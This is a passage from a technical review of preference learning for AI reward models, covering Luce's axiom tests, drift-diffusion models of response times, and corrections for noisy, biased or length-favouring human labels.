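Each test used three answers. The first came from a model such as Llama 3.1 70B, the second from an outsider, and the third from either a sibling of the first model or an unrelated model of similar strength. Under Luce's axiom, the third answer does not affect the odds between the other two, so those odds should be the same whichever model supplies it. If the sibling takes votes mainly from the first model, the outsider's odds against the first model should be higher when the sibling is included.

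The outsider's log-odds against the first model rose by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), and the estimate was positive for all four judges. An increase of that size turns an even split between the two into about 52.5 to 47.5. An exact copy of the first model that took votes only from it would halve its share and raise the outsider's log-odds by 0.69, about seven times the measured effect.

That figure pools the choices over all 200 requests. When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices on the same request, the average shift was only 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. Two judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, still showed a clear shift of 0.12 each, but the other two did not. Pooling different requests can explain the difference between the two averages. When one Llama model writes the best answer, the other often writes a strong one too, so the second takes votes from the first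 on the requests that the first would have won. The pooled odds then change even if the odds on each request obey Luce's axiom.

A separate test found a similarity effect that mixed requests cannot explain. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied Jev, an AI service that sorts texts into categories and returns a probability for each category. They compared Jev's results on the same texts with and without an extra category. Adding a category that resembled the strongest wrong answer moved the log-odds by 0.10 toward the right answer. When they instead added a paraphrase of that wrong answer, the right answer's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas Luce's axiom predicts a fall to about 49%. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the two wrong answers' combined probability, so Jev did not treat them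 as fully equivalent. Even an unrelated category shifted the odds somewhat, in varying directions. The sorting task has right answers, so the result may not apply to judgments of taste.

The best evidence about people comes from PRISM, where 1,396 participants rated two to four answers on one screen. Bakshi and colleagues subtracted each model's average rating and checked whether the remaining variation was correlated between models. The correlation was 0.50 for versions of one model, 0.27 for different sizes of one model and 0.33 for models from the same lab, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. Correlated noise would produce this pattern, but so would stable differences in taste between people.

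The evidence from people's choices is weaker. Bakshi and colleagues treated the highest-rated answer as the person's choice and tested whether people became more likely to choose an unrelated model over a given model when a model related to the given one was also shown. The shift in odds was 0.17, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.39, when the related model was another version, and close to zero when it was another size or another model from the same lab. The only clear case was Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1, with a shift of 0.40, and these two models were so alike that they sometimes gave identical answers.

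## What response times and gaze add to choices

If only votes are recorded, a vote for a chatbot's answer after two seconds looks the same as one after two minutes. People usually decide faster when they find one option clearly better, so response times may add information to the votes. In particular, they could help determine whether a nearly even split means that the options are close in value or that people chose between them carelessly, which choices alone cannot show.

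### The drift-diffusion model

The standard psychological model of choices and response times is the drift-diffusion model, which describes a decision as a running total of evidence. The total starts at zero, rises with evidence for A and falls with evidence for B. It drifts at an average rate μ, equal to the reward difference r_A − r_B, with random fluctuations that have a variance of one per unit of time. The person chooses A if the total reaches +a first and B if it reaches −a first. The barrier a represents caution, because a person with a higher barrier waits for more evidence, takes longer and makes fewer mistakes.

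Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the two formulas that matter here:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−2aμ))

average time = (a/μ) × tanh(aμ)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. If the options are equally good, μ is zero and the average time is a². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a, so in this model the rationality parameter β measures how cautious the person is.

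How often a person chooses A depends only on the product aμ. But if we count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(aμ), and dividing this average by the average response time gives μ/a. We can then calculate μ and a separately from aμ and μ/a. The table shows this calculation for two people who choose A equally often.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
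| Caution (a) | 1 | 2 |
| Drift (μ) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Choices of A | 73% | 73% |
| Average choice | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Average time | 0.92 | 3.70 |
| Average choice divided by average time (μ/a) | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The second person sees half as large a difference between the options but is twice as cautious. Based on choices alone, the two people seem to have equally strong preferences, since aμ is 0.5 for both. The ratio in the last row overstates the difference, making the first person's preference seem four times as strong when it is only twice as strong. Multiplying aμ by μ/a and taking the square root gives the correct values of μ, which are 0.5 and 0.25.

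### What the calculation assumes

This works only if the random fluctuations are equally strong in every comparison. Doubling the drift, the barrier and the standard deviation of the fluctuations changes neither the choices nor the response times. If judging legal arguments is twice as noisy as judging jokes, someone with a drift of 1 and a barrier of 2 on legal arguments will produce the same data as the first person in the table does on jokes. An observer who assumes equal noise would estimate a drift of 0.5 instead of 1.

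The observer must also subtract non-decision time from the recorded time to get the time spent deciding. Non-decision time includes the time people take to read the options and click a button.

The assumption that the evidence starts midway between the barriers is easy to check, because it implies that choices of A and choices of B on the same pair should take equally long. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, note that errors are often faster than correct answers on difficult tasks. Psychologists have therefore extended the model to let the starting point vary between decisions.

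### Preferences under unknown noise

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time will tell*, assume much less about how people decide, but infer only which option a person prefers. In their model, the difference in utility between A and B fluctuates from one occasion to the next. The person picks whichever option seems better at the time, and picks faster when the difference is larger. The fluctuations can follow any distribution with an average of zero.

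Under these assumptions, the option a person chooses more often can have the lower utility. Suppose A seems better by 1 on 60% of occasions and B seems better by 4 on the other 40%. The person usually chooses A, but A's average advantage is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1, so B has the higher utility.

The theorem gives a condition under which this cannot happen. Let p_A be the share of choices that go to A, and let F_A(t) be the share of those choices that take no longer than t. The data reveal that A is at least as good as B if

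p_A × F_A(t) ≥ p_B × F_B(t) for every time t

The condition is that, by any deadline, the person has chosen A at least as often as B. A choice made before a given deadline means that the chosen option's lead was above a certain size. If the condition holds, leads above any given size are at least as common for A as for B, so B cannot lead on average.

In the example, the choices of B are faster. At an early deadline B is ahead by 40 to 0, but in the end A is ahead by 60 to 40, so the condition holds for neither option. It should hold for neither, because the choices of B would still be faster if B's lead were 1.2 instead of 4, and the average would then favour A by 0.12. If B's lead were only 0.5, the choices of A would be faster, A would be ahead at every deadline, and the data would reveal a preference for A.

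Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that standard random utility models and drift-diffusion models always produce data that meet the condition. If the noise is symmetric, response times can reveal preferences between options that the person never compared.

The theorem allows for noise whose distribution is unknown, but not for bias. If an annotator always overrates the longer answer by the same amount, the errors no longer average to zero around the annotator's considered preference, and the preference inferred using the theorem may be a preference for length.

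### Reward models trained on simulated times

Developers usually have only one choice for each pair of answers, so they can't average the choices and times for a pair. Sawarni and colleagues instead train a reward model on all pairs at once, using a simplified version of the theory called the EZ diffusion model. Their method first estimates how long each comparison takes on average, then uses that estimate to learn the rewards. In a naive version, any error in the estimated times directly distorts the rewards. Their training loss cancels such errors to first order, so small errors in the times affect the rewards much less.

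Response times help most when nearly everyone makes the same choice. With a barrier of 1, raising the drift from 2 to 3 raises the share who choose A from 98.2% to 99.8%, a difference that takes many votes to detect. The same change cuts the average response time by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33. When rewards are a weighted sum of known features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while that of their estimate, which also uses response times, grows only polynomially.

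One simulation used random neural networks as the true rewards and generated choices and response times for 2,000 pairs. Adding response times reduced the mean squared error of the learned rewards from 13.1 to 9.3 at a barrier of 0.5, and from 20.2 to 10.1 at a barrier of 2.5. Decisions improved less. The reward lost by choosing according to the learned model fell by 15% and 18%, and the naive version did almost as well on this measure.

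They also tested the method on images from a real dataset, Pick-a-Pic, but again simulated the choices and response times. These experiments show how much response times would help if people decided as the model assumes, but do not test whether they do. When the barrier is unknown, the method estimates μ/a. This is harmless if everyone is equally cautious on every pair, but the ratio can be badly misleading if caution varies, as with the two people in the first table.

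Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use only the order of the response times instead of the formulas. They sort each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest, so slow readers are never compared with fast ones, and train the reward model to give faster choices larger reward differences. A comparison interrupted by a ten-minute break counts only as the slowest in its group. In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, the method matched the standard Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% of the data. It needed no change when the times came from a drift-diffusion process instead of a simpler formula.

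### Averaging over people who disagree

Echenique and colleagues tested these ideas on real response times from an experiment in which people chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to 100 choices from each participant and predicted 40 others, with an average error rate of 6%. Using response times gave better predictions than using choices alone. It also changed the estimated preferences, making participants look more patient.

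A later paper, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026), used the same experiment to study anonymous people with different preferences. Bradley–Terry rewards ignore how much each person cares, so the researchers propose measuring this by how quickly people choose. In the Pell Grant example, with a barrier of 1, the drift-diffusion model predicts that a user who loses 1 unit of utility from the information takes 0.76 time units on average to choose, and one who gains 20 units takes 0.05.

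Their method gives each choice a weight that depends on its response time, positive for A and negative for B, and averages the weights. They prove that exactly one smooth weighting recovers the average drift whatever the mix of preferences. With a barrier of 1, a choice of A after 0.2 time units counts as 4, one after 0.5 as about 1, and one after 1 as 0.16. Each person needs to make only one choice, and the data can be anonymous. If the barrier is unknown, the method can estimate it from how rare very fast choices are, because they become rarer as the barrier rises.

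But everyone must have the same barrier. The weights also make the result depend heavily on the fastest choices, where an error in the recorded time changes the weight most. If clicking a button adds 0.3 to a decision that took 0.2, the weight falls from 4 to 1. The average drift is an average utility only if a given difference in utility produces the same drift in everyone, and a person who decides quickly may care more or may just think faster.

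In the payment experiment, the researchers pooled 13,793 choices from 98 people and tried to recover the average preference from anonymous samples. They compared the direction of each estimate with a target using cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. With 5,000 choices, the method that used response times reached about 0.998, an error of a little under 4 degrees, while the Bradley–Terry fit levelled off at 0.993–0.994, an error of between 6 and 7 degrees. The improvement is small, and the options in each pair differed only in amount and delay. The target was also the average of Bradley–Terry fits to each participant's choices, so it includes no independent measure of how much each person cared.

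Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study whether a single model can predict a new person's choices from a few examples, without further training. They prove that their model cannot do this in general from choices alone, even with unlimited examples, but can if it also receives response times. The failure comes partly from the model, a one-layer transformer that must convert the average of the person's choices into rewards with a fixed linear rule. Under their assumptions, ordinary logistic regression on the same choices would recover the person's rewards. The result therefore shows that response times make the problem easier for a simple model, but not that choices lack the necessary information.

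### Times and gaze on a task with a right answer

Xing examined how much information real response times contain, using an experiment in which the true difference between the options is known. In each of 31,854 trials, one of 25 participants saw two rotated bars and had to choose the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the gap between the bars at one of seven levels, from 3 in favour of one bar through zero to 3 in favour of the other.

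Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. The drift-diffusion model fits these numbers fairly well. The log-odds of a correct choice rose by 1.14 per level, which under the model implies that deciding at the largest gap should take 55% as long as deciding on a tie. Total response time at the largest gap was 64% of that on ties, which matches the prediction if about 0.4 seconds of every response was spent seeing the bars and pressing a key. This check is rough because it treats the participants as one person. The rise in log-odds per level ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants, a sixfold difference in β on the same task.

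From a single choice, Xing could learn which bar was probably better (0.33 bits of information about the signed gap) but almost nothing about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits). The response time provided 0.035 bits about the size, which is far more than the choice did but still very little. Even if the information from separate trials added up perfectly, Xing would need about 29 response times to get one bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question about the size, and preference datasets usually have only one choice per pair.

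The experimenters also tracked participants' eyes. At a given gap, each extra second they looked at one bar rather than the other went with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it. That would turn an even split into 71 to 29, and is almost as large as the effect of one level of the gap. In the formula from the first section, this would be a pull b. A well-known extension of the drift-diffusion model explains such effects by letting the drift change with the option the person is looking at. If the option they aren't looking at counts half as much, two options worth 1 each produce a drift of +0.5 during looks at A and −0.5 during looks at B, so whichever option they look at longer has an advantage.

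But people may also look longer at an option because they are already leaning toward it. Xing points out that the data are observational and can't show whether looking influences preference or preference influences looking. Judging angles also differs from judging chatbot answers, because every participant was trying to give the same right answer.

### Times for long answers

Response times are much harder to interpret when the options are texts. At 240 words a minute, reading two 200-word answers takes 100 seconds, and reading two 400-word answers takes 200. If deciding takes another 10 seconds either way, a developer who doesn't subtract reading time will see averages of 110 and 210 seconds. With the same split of votes, the ratio of choice to time will be about half as large for the longer pair, as though people cared half as much about the difference. In Xing's data, the whole effect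 of the gap was 0.8 seconds, which would be hard to detect among differences this large.

Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that non-decision time may depend on the text in language tasks. They prove that small errors in it have little effect on their method, but a one-minute error is large for a decision that takes ten seconds. Subtracting an estimated reading time may not be enough, because people start to judge an answer while they are still reading it, and some skim. Pauses also cause problems for methods that use average response times. If an annotator spends 60 seconds on each of nine comparisons and 660 seconds on a tenth because of a phone call, the average doubles to 120 seconds.

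People look longer at a long answer because it has more words, so looking time partly measures length. If looking longer also makes people more likely to choose an answer, length could bias their choices partly through gaze. But a developer who corrected for looking time would also lose some information about quality, because people also look longer at an answer when it is good.

In the most direct test on language data, response time performed poorly as a measure of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues applied their method to MultiPref, which records how long 227 annotators took to compare answers. They ranked each time only against times from the same annotator on comparisons of similar length. They measured each reward model's accuracy on other preferences from MultiPref and on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models.

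Two other measures did better. Using annotators' statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using the agreement among the four annotators of each pair raised it by 3.0 points, but agreement is calculated from choices, so it includes any bias the annotators share.

Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the MultiPref procedure distorted the response times, because annotators also had to rate several qualities of the answers and justify their choice before moving on. This is plausible, and a simpler procedure might give better results. But datasets with suitable response times are scarce. Echenique and colleagues observe that standard datasets for training language models omit them, although recording them would take little effort.

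### Which explanations response times can separate

Even perfectly measured decision times would rule out only some explanations of a split vote. The table gives the decision times that the drift-diffusion model predicts for the earlier example, in which 60 of 100 people choose A. The barrier is 1 in every row except the second.

| Explanation | Average time to choose A | Average time to choose B |
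|---|---|---|
| A is better by 0.2, and people compare the answers carefully | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| A is better by 2, but people skim (barrier of 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A is better by 2, but the difference is hard to spot and produces a tenth of the usual drift | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The answers are equal, but A's style adds 0.2 to the drift | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The answers are equal, but people lean toward A before they start reading | 0.85 | 1.12 |
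| 60 people strongly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B (drift of 5 either way) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Skimming is the easiest to recognize because choices are both fast and close to even. A divided public also chooses fast, and its averages match those of a hasty public whose members all slightly prefer A and have a barrier of 0.45. A developer who doesn't know the barrier can't tell the two apart from averages alone. The spread of response times would help, since their standard deviation is 0.09 for the divided public and 0.16 for the hasty one, but asking the same people again would help more.

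An initial lean toward A, for example because it appears on the left, makes choices of A faster than choices of B. This is the only kind of bias that is detectable from response times, though a similar difference would appear if people disagreed about which option is better and those who prefer A felt more strongly than those who prefer B.

The other three explanations predict the same response times. Xing argues that response time is enough for a developer to distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that people failed to detect. According to the table, this is true if people missed the difference because they stopped too early. If they searched carefully and still missed a subtle error, they would be as slow and as evenly split as people comparing two equally good answers.

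A strong bias can even make people choose quickly. Suppose B is better by 0.5, but A's confident tone adds 1.5 to the drift in A's favour. The total drift is then 1, so 88% of people choose A, in 0.76 time units on average. Unbiased people who consider A better by 1 would produce the same choices and times. A method that treats faster choices as stronger preferences would therefore give A the higher reward and count these votes as better evidence than slower votes from people who noticed that B was better.

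## Corrections for noise, bias and context, and what their results show

To correct for distorted choices during training, developers first have to assume what caused the distortion. Different corrections assume random errors, biases that an AI judge can recognize, a taste for a particular feature, or the influence of other options. A better score for the corrected model supports the assumption only if methods that don't make it would have scored worse.

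### Undoing random flips

The simplest correction assumes that annotators record the wrong answer at random on a certain share of comparisons, called the flip rate (η). If 80% of people prefer A and the flip rate is 20%, A gets 68% of the votes. A developer who knows the flip rate can work backwards:

true share = (observed share − η)/(1 − 2η)

This gives (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.8, and the log-odds rise from 0.75 to 1.39.

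Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, build this calculation into training. If Δ is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, their loss is

−log[(exp(Δ) + a)/(exp(Δ) + 1)], with a = η/(1 − η)

Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of the probability of the label, which includes both the case where the annotator preferred that answer and recorded it correctly and the case where they preferred the other and made a mistake. When η is zero, it is the standard loss. The two losses differ most on labels to which the model assigns very low probability. If the model scores the chosen answer 5 lower than the rejected one, raising Δ by a small amount reduces the standard loss by 0.99 times that amount. With η at 20%, it reduces the corrected loss by only 0.02 times that amount, because a mistake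 is the more likely explanation for the label.

An older correction, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label and divides the result by 1 − 2η, where η is the flip rate. Neither method works when η is 50%, because the labels then contain no information.

Wang and colleagues tested their method by reversing 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in real datasets. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the trained model's summaries to those of the same model before preference training.

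| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard direct preference optimization | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| IPO, a variant that does not model flips | 86.5% | 80.3% | 69.3% |
| Older correction for flips | 85.9% | 83.5% | 77.3% |
| Wang and colleagues' correction | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |

Both corrections lose about 9 points between the first and last columns, while IPO loses 17, so modelling flips helps against random flips. With no added flips, the corrections still score 14 points higher than standard training. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains to noise already in the data, but IPO gained just as much without modelling flips, so standard training may instead have fitted the labels too closely.

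Wang and colleagues also assume that every pair has a right answer, which annotators would always choose if they made no mistakes. Under that assumption, a developer who doesn't know the flip rate can safely overestimate it. But suppose 60% of people choose A because they slightly prefer it, or because the public is divided. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 40% calculates a true share of (0.6 − 0.4)/0.2 = 100%, and the model learns that everybody prefers A.

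### Errors that share a direction

These corrections move the observed share further from 50%, which increases the error if the majority is wrong. Suppose B is the better answer, but A is longer and gets 65% of the votes. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, the correction turns 65% into 75% and so increases the reward of the worse answer. Wang and colleagues allow the flip rate to vary between pairs as long as it is always below half. A shared bias can raise it to half or more on the pairs where the longer answer is worse.

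Some systematic errors are less harmful than this. For example, annotators might make mistakes on 10% of pairs when the better answer is on the left and 30% when it is on the right. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that if each answer is equally likely to appear on either side, these mistakes have the same effect as random flips at the average rate, here 20%. Randomizing the order does not protect against a bias toward length in this way.

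In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) compared the two kinds of error in a simulation where the true reward was a weighted sum of features. They measured the angle between the true and learned weights. With random flips, the angle was 0.38 radians (22 degrees), whether or not they corrected for the flip rate. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the angle was 0.59 radians (34 degrees), with or without the correction. The correction brought the weights closer to the right size but didn't change their direction.

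Luo and colleagues' own method is meant to identify individual wrong labels. It gives less weight to labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions, and can reverse those labels. When errors were tied to a feature, it reduced the angle only to 0.57. This is unsurprising, because the predictions of a model that has already learned the bias will tend to conflict with the unbiased labels.

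Having only one label per pair also limits what anyone can infer. Luo and colleagues consider an observer who knows the true rewards and must decide whether a label has been flipped, given even prior odds. If the rewards differ by 1, the observer will be wrong 27% of the time, because people choose the lower-reward answer that often even without a flip.

In a test with a language model, Luo and colleagues flipped 10–30% of the labels at random. Answers from their model beat those of a model trained in the standard way on the original labels 54.1% of the time. Another method, PLC-DPO, had a win rate of 54.0%, although the labels it corrected were no more likely to have been flipped than labels picked at random. A high win rate is therefore poor evidence that a method has identified which labels are wrong.

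### A rationality parameter for each comparison

Horter and colleagues address systematic errors by giving each comparison its own β, instead of fitting one per person or type of feedback. An AI judge estimates the probability D that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and β is then

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of the two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β was 0.95 at D = 0.3 and 0.05 at D = 0.5.

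Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions designed to trigger biases. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy, and CogBias has about 29,000 on 29 biases. For each question, they paired the correct answer with one that shows the bias. They created the labels themselves instead of collecting human choices, with three labels favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer. The table shows how often the language model later answered new questions correctly.

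| Training | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Same β for every label | about 1.7% | 9–10% |
| β set by the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The BRU test had only 21 questions, so the gain over the untrained model on that test could be due to chance, but the differences from training with a constant β are far too large to be explained that way.

Horter and colleagues describe a lower β as giving a comparison less weight. This is misleading if all the labels on a pair have the same β. Suppose 75% of them favour the biased answer, which is a log-odds of 1.1. The inferred reward gap is 1.1 if β is 1, but 2.2 if β is 0.5, because less careful people would reach 75% only if the gap were larger. Lowering β for the whole pair therefore increases the biased answer's inferred advantage. In line with this, the method failed on BRU when β depended on the question but not on the chosen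 answer, with the model correct 9.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% for a constant β.

The method can reverse the ranking because the judge gives different values of β to the two possible choices. Let d be the reward of the biased answer minus that of the correct one, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). For three biased labels and one correct label, the loss is

−3 log σ(β_biased × d) − log σ(−β_correct × d)

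At d = 0, its slope is (β_correct − 3β_biased)/2, so training ranks the correct answer higher only if β_correct is more than three times β_biased. With β_correct = 0.95 and β_biased = 0.05, the correct answer ends up about 2.5 ahead, even though it has only a quarter of the labels.

The formula cannot describe a real annotator's choices, because at d = −2.5 it gives a 47% chance of choosing the biased answer and a 92% chance of choosing the correct one, which add up to more than 100%. The method is better understood as a way to overrule labels that the judge rates as biased than as a model of people's rationality.

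The results therefore depend on the judge. On the 21 types of bias in CogBias where the judge identified the more biased answer over 85% of the time, accuracy was more than 80 points higher than with a constant β. On the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find the types where the judge was usually wrong, and reversed its scores on them. The experiment shows that an accurate judge can overcome a three-to-one majority of wrong labels. But these questions have correct answers, so the researchers could check the judge. If a judge rated brief answers as biased, the same formula would train the model to write long ones.

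### Subtracting a named bias

Ferrara and colleagues train the language model together with bias terms for features that the developer names, without using an AI judge. Because the bias terms partly explain choices in the direction of the bias, those choices affect the language model less than usual, while choices against the bias affect it more.

They first tested the method on answers signed with first names. Simulated annotators favoured names associated with women and with Black people, on average by about 1 in log-odds, regardless of the answer's quality. The starting model used each group of names about equally often. Standard training raised the probability of a woman's name to 0.96 and of a name associated with Black people to 0.99. With the bias terms, they were 0.55 and 0.61 in the smaller of two models. Across both models and both features, the method removed 81–95% of the shift.

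This shows that the training procedure works when its assumptions are true, because Ferrara and colleagues generated the votes with the same formula that the method uses to correct them. Since the annotators' average bias cannot be inferred from the votes, the method by default keeps the feature about as common as it was in the starting model. That was the right target here because the names were irrelevant and the starting model was balanced. If the starting model had signed 80% of its answers with women's names, the default would have kept that imbalance.

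The developer also has to name every bias. When Ferrara and colleagues named only one of two biases, the method removed only part of it and left the other in the model.

For a test with real annotators, Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref and counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other one. Standard training lengthened the smaller model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens (words or parts of words), and the bias term removed about half of that increase. Because nobody knows whether half is the right amount, they also compared how accurately the trained model predicted new labels on pairs that differed greatly in length and on other pairs. With standard training, the model was 13 percentage points more accurate on the pairs that differed greatly in length, and the bias term reduced this gap to 2 points or less.

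They interpret a smaller gap as less bias. But if people have good reasons for wanting longer answers, a model that has learned those reasons should also do well on pairs that differ in length.

### When a taste for length is a bias

Whether a preference for longer answers is a bias depends on why people have it. A longer answer about how to repair a bicycle may include steps the reader needs, but three more paragraphs don't help someone who asks for the capital of Peru.

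*One Bias After Another* (2026) gives a workable definition of length bias for questions with a right answer. Length should make no difference to the reward when correctness is the same, and verbosity should never lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer. This does not require reward models to ignore length altogether. Arithmetic problems are a convenient test because one can shorten or pad a solution without making it wrong. The definition is harder to apply to advice or explanations, where a longer answer usually contains different information.

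Human votes can provide some evidence for questions without a right answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects Arena votes in which the visitor preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length and formatting will get these pairs wrong. But a model that always scores the shorter answer higher would get 100%, so a fair test also needs pairs where visitors preferred the longer answer.

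Arena itself adjusts its ranking for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for length, headers, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of A over B = score of A − score of B + γ × style difference

The length term is the difference in length divided by the combined length of both answers, so 20 extra tokens count for 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 500 and 520. The regression estimates γ together with the scores, and length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose considerably.

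This doesn't prove that the smaller models had been winning through style alone. Li and colleagues caution that their analysis is observational and that longer answers may also be better. For example, a model that explains its reasoning step by step may give longer and more accurate answers. The regression can attribute some of that accuracy to length and so lower the scores of models that reason carefully. Li and colleagues proposed randomized trials to measure the effect of length directly.

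Other adjustments raise the same question to different degrees. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to emojis and emotional tone, which some users may value for their own sake. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also adjusts for loading time. This adjustment is easier to justify in a ranking of answer quality because loading time is not part of the answer.

### Removing one bias and strengthening another

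Penalizing a feature can have side effects, even when everyone agrees that the feature deserves no reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted points for every token. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both shifts.

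Lamparth and colleagues explain that reward models also favour confident answers, so once length stops raising the reward, training exploits that preference instead. Hedging adds words, so a length penalty also discourages it directly. The penalty may have removed useful reasoning too, which would be overcorrection.

Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar substitution when they applied an existing length correction at its published strength. Answers shrank sharply, to 138 tokens, and 70% used Markdown formatting, compared with 62% after standard training.

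Developers often test a correction by scoring a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish a correction that worked from one that overcorrected or strengthened another bias, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The trained model writes new answers, whose biases depend partly on the model the developer started from. The tester therefore has to examine answers from the trained model and measure other features as well as the one the correction targets. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to establish success.

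A developer who has some trusted labels can correct a bias without identifying it. *ABC-Align* compares an AI teacher's labels with human labels on the same pairs, estimates how the teacher's errors affect training, and uses that estimate to correct the effect of the teacher's labels on many other pairs. It relies more on the human labels when the teacher's bias is large compared with the random error in a small human sample. The method treats the human labels as correct, so it cannot remove the human annotators' own biases.

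### Terms for the other options

The corrections so far concern the two answers or the annotator. In *DeepHalo*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) model the effect of the rest of the menu. They split the utility of an option A into a part that doesn't depend on the menu, a part for each other option, a part for each pair of other options, and so on:

utility of A = v_A + sum of v_A(k) + sum of v_A(k, l) + …

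The letters k and l stand for other options on the menu. The term v_A(k) is positive if k is a decoy that makes A look good, and negative if k is a near-copy that takes A's share. The term v_A(k, l) is positive if A becomes more attractive as a compromise between the extremes k and l. A neural network estimates these terms from the features of the options, and the developer can limit how many other options act together.

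Choices reveal only how context changes the utility of one option relative to another. In Simonson's experiment, a decoy raised the cheaper beer's share from 31% to 43%. If we ignore the few students who may have chosen the decoy itself, the log-odds of choosing the cheaper beer over the better one rose from −0.80 to −0.28. The decoy could have raised the cheaper beer's utility by 0.52 or lowered the better beer's by the same amount. Both explanations predict the same choices from these menus.

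DeepHalo predicted real choices better than most of the models its designers compared it with. The table converts their results into the typical probability each model assigned to the option people chose. RUMnet is a neural network that allows for varied tastes but has no context terms.

| Choices | Standard model | RUMnet | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of transport in London | 42.1% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
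| Hotels on the travel site Expedia | 7.2% | 7.6% | 8.0% |

Most of the improvement on London transport, and about half of the improvement on hotels, came without any context terms. The rest may not all be due to context effects. If a website shows expensive hotels to people who are likely to book them, the menu contains information about the customer, and a context term can pick up differences in taste. An experiment that assigned menus at random would avoid this problem.

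On another set of travel choices, a version of DeepHalo limited to the effects of at most two other options fitted almost as well as one without the limit. This is encouraging because the number of possible terms grows very quickly with the number of options.

The designers did not test DeepHalo on comparisons of AI answers, and it would help little in analyzing ordinary preference data. When every menu contains only two answers, A and B, people never judge A against B without B present, so the data can't separate B's effect on A from the answers' utilities. Even with larger menus, the model would predict how a decoy changes choices but not which menu brings out people's considered preferences.

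### The objection from paternalism

Unless someone has clicked the wrong button, these corrections give their choice a meaning they may not accept. Horter and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, asking what it means to recover a person's true preference when that person expressed a different one. They also see a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule explicit feedback.

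They reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This reply is convincing for many of their test questions. Someone who thinks a coin is due to land heads after a run of tails has made a mistake about probability and would probably want to correct it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment supports this, since many participants changed their choices after seeing that they had broken a rule they endorsed.

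The reply is weaker for matters of taste, where experiments don't show which choice is mistaken. An AI judge that has learned the names of biases may also mistake unusual but sincere preferences for biases. For example, a person who pays to keep a familiar doctor might look irrationally attached to the status quo.

Horter and colleagues also argue that mental shortcuts that save people time have no such benefit in an AI system, and that users may accept its answers with little questioning. These are good reasons not to train a medical chatbot to copy a doctor's habit of sticking to the first diagnosis, but they are weaker when the chatbot is supposed to learn how a particular person wants to be spoken to.

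Leaving the data uncorrected is not neutral either. If annotators favour long answers out of habit, a model trained on their choices may give long answers to users who never asked for them, and those users could fairly object.

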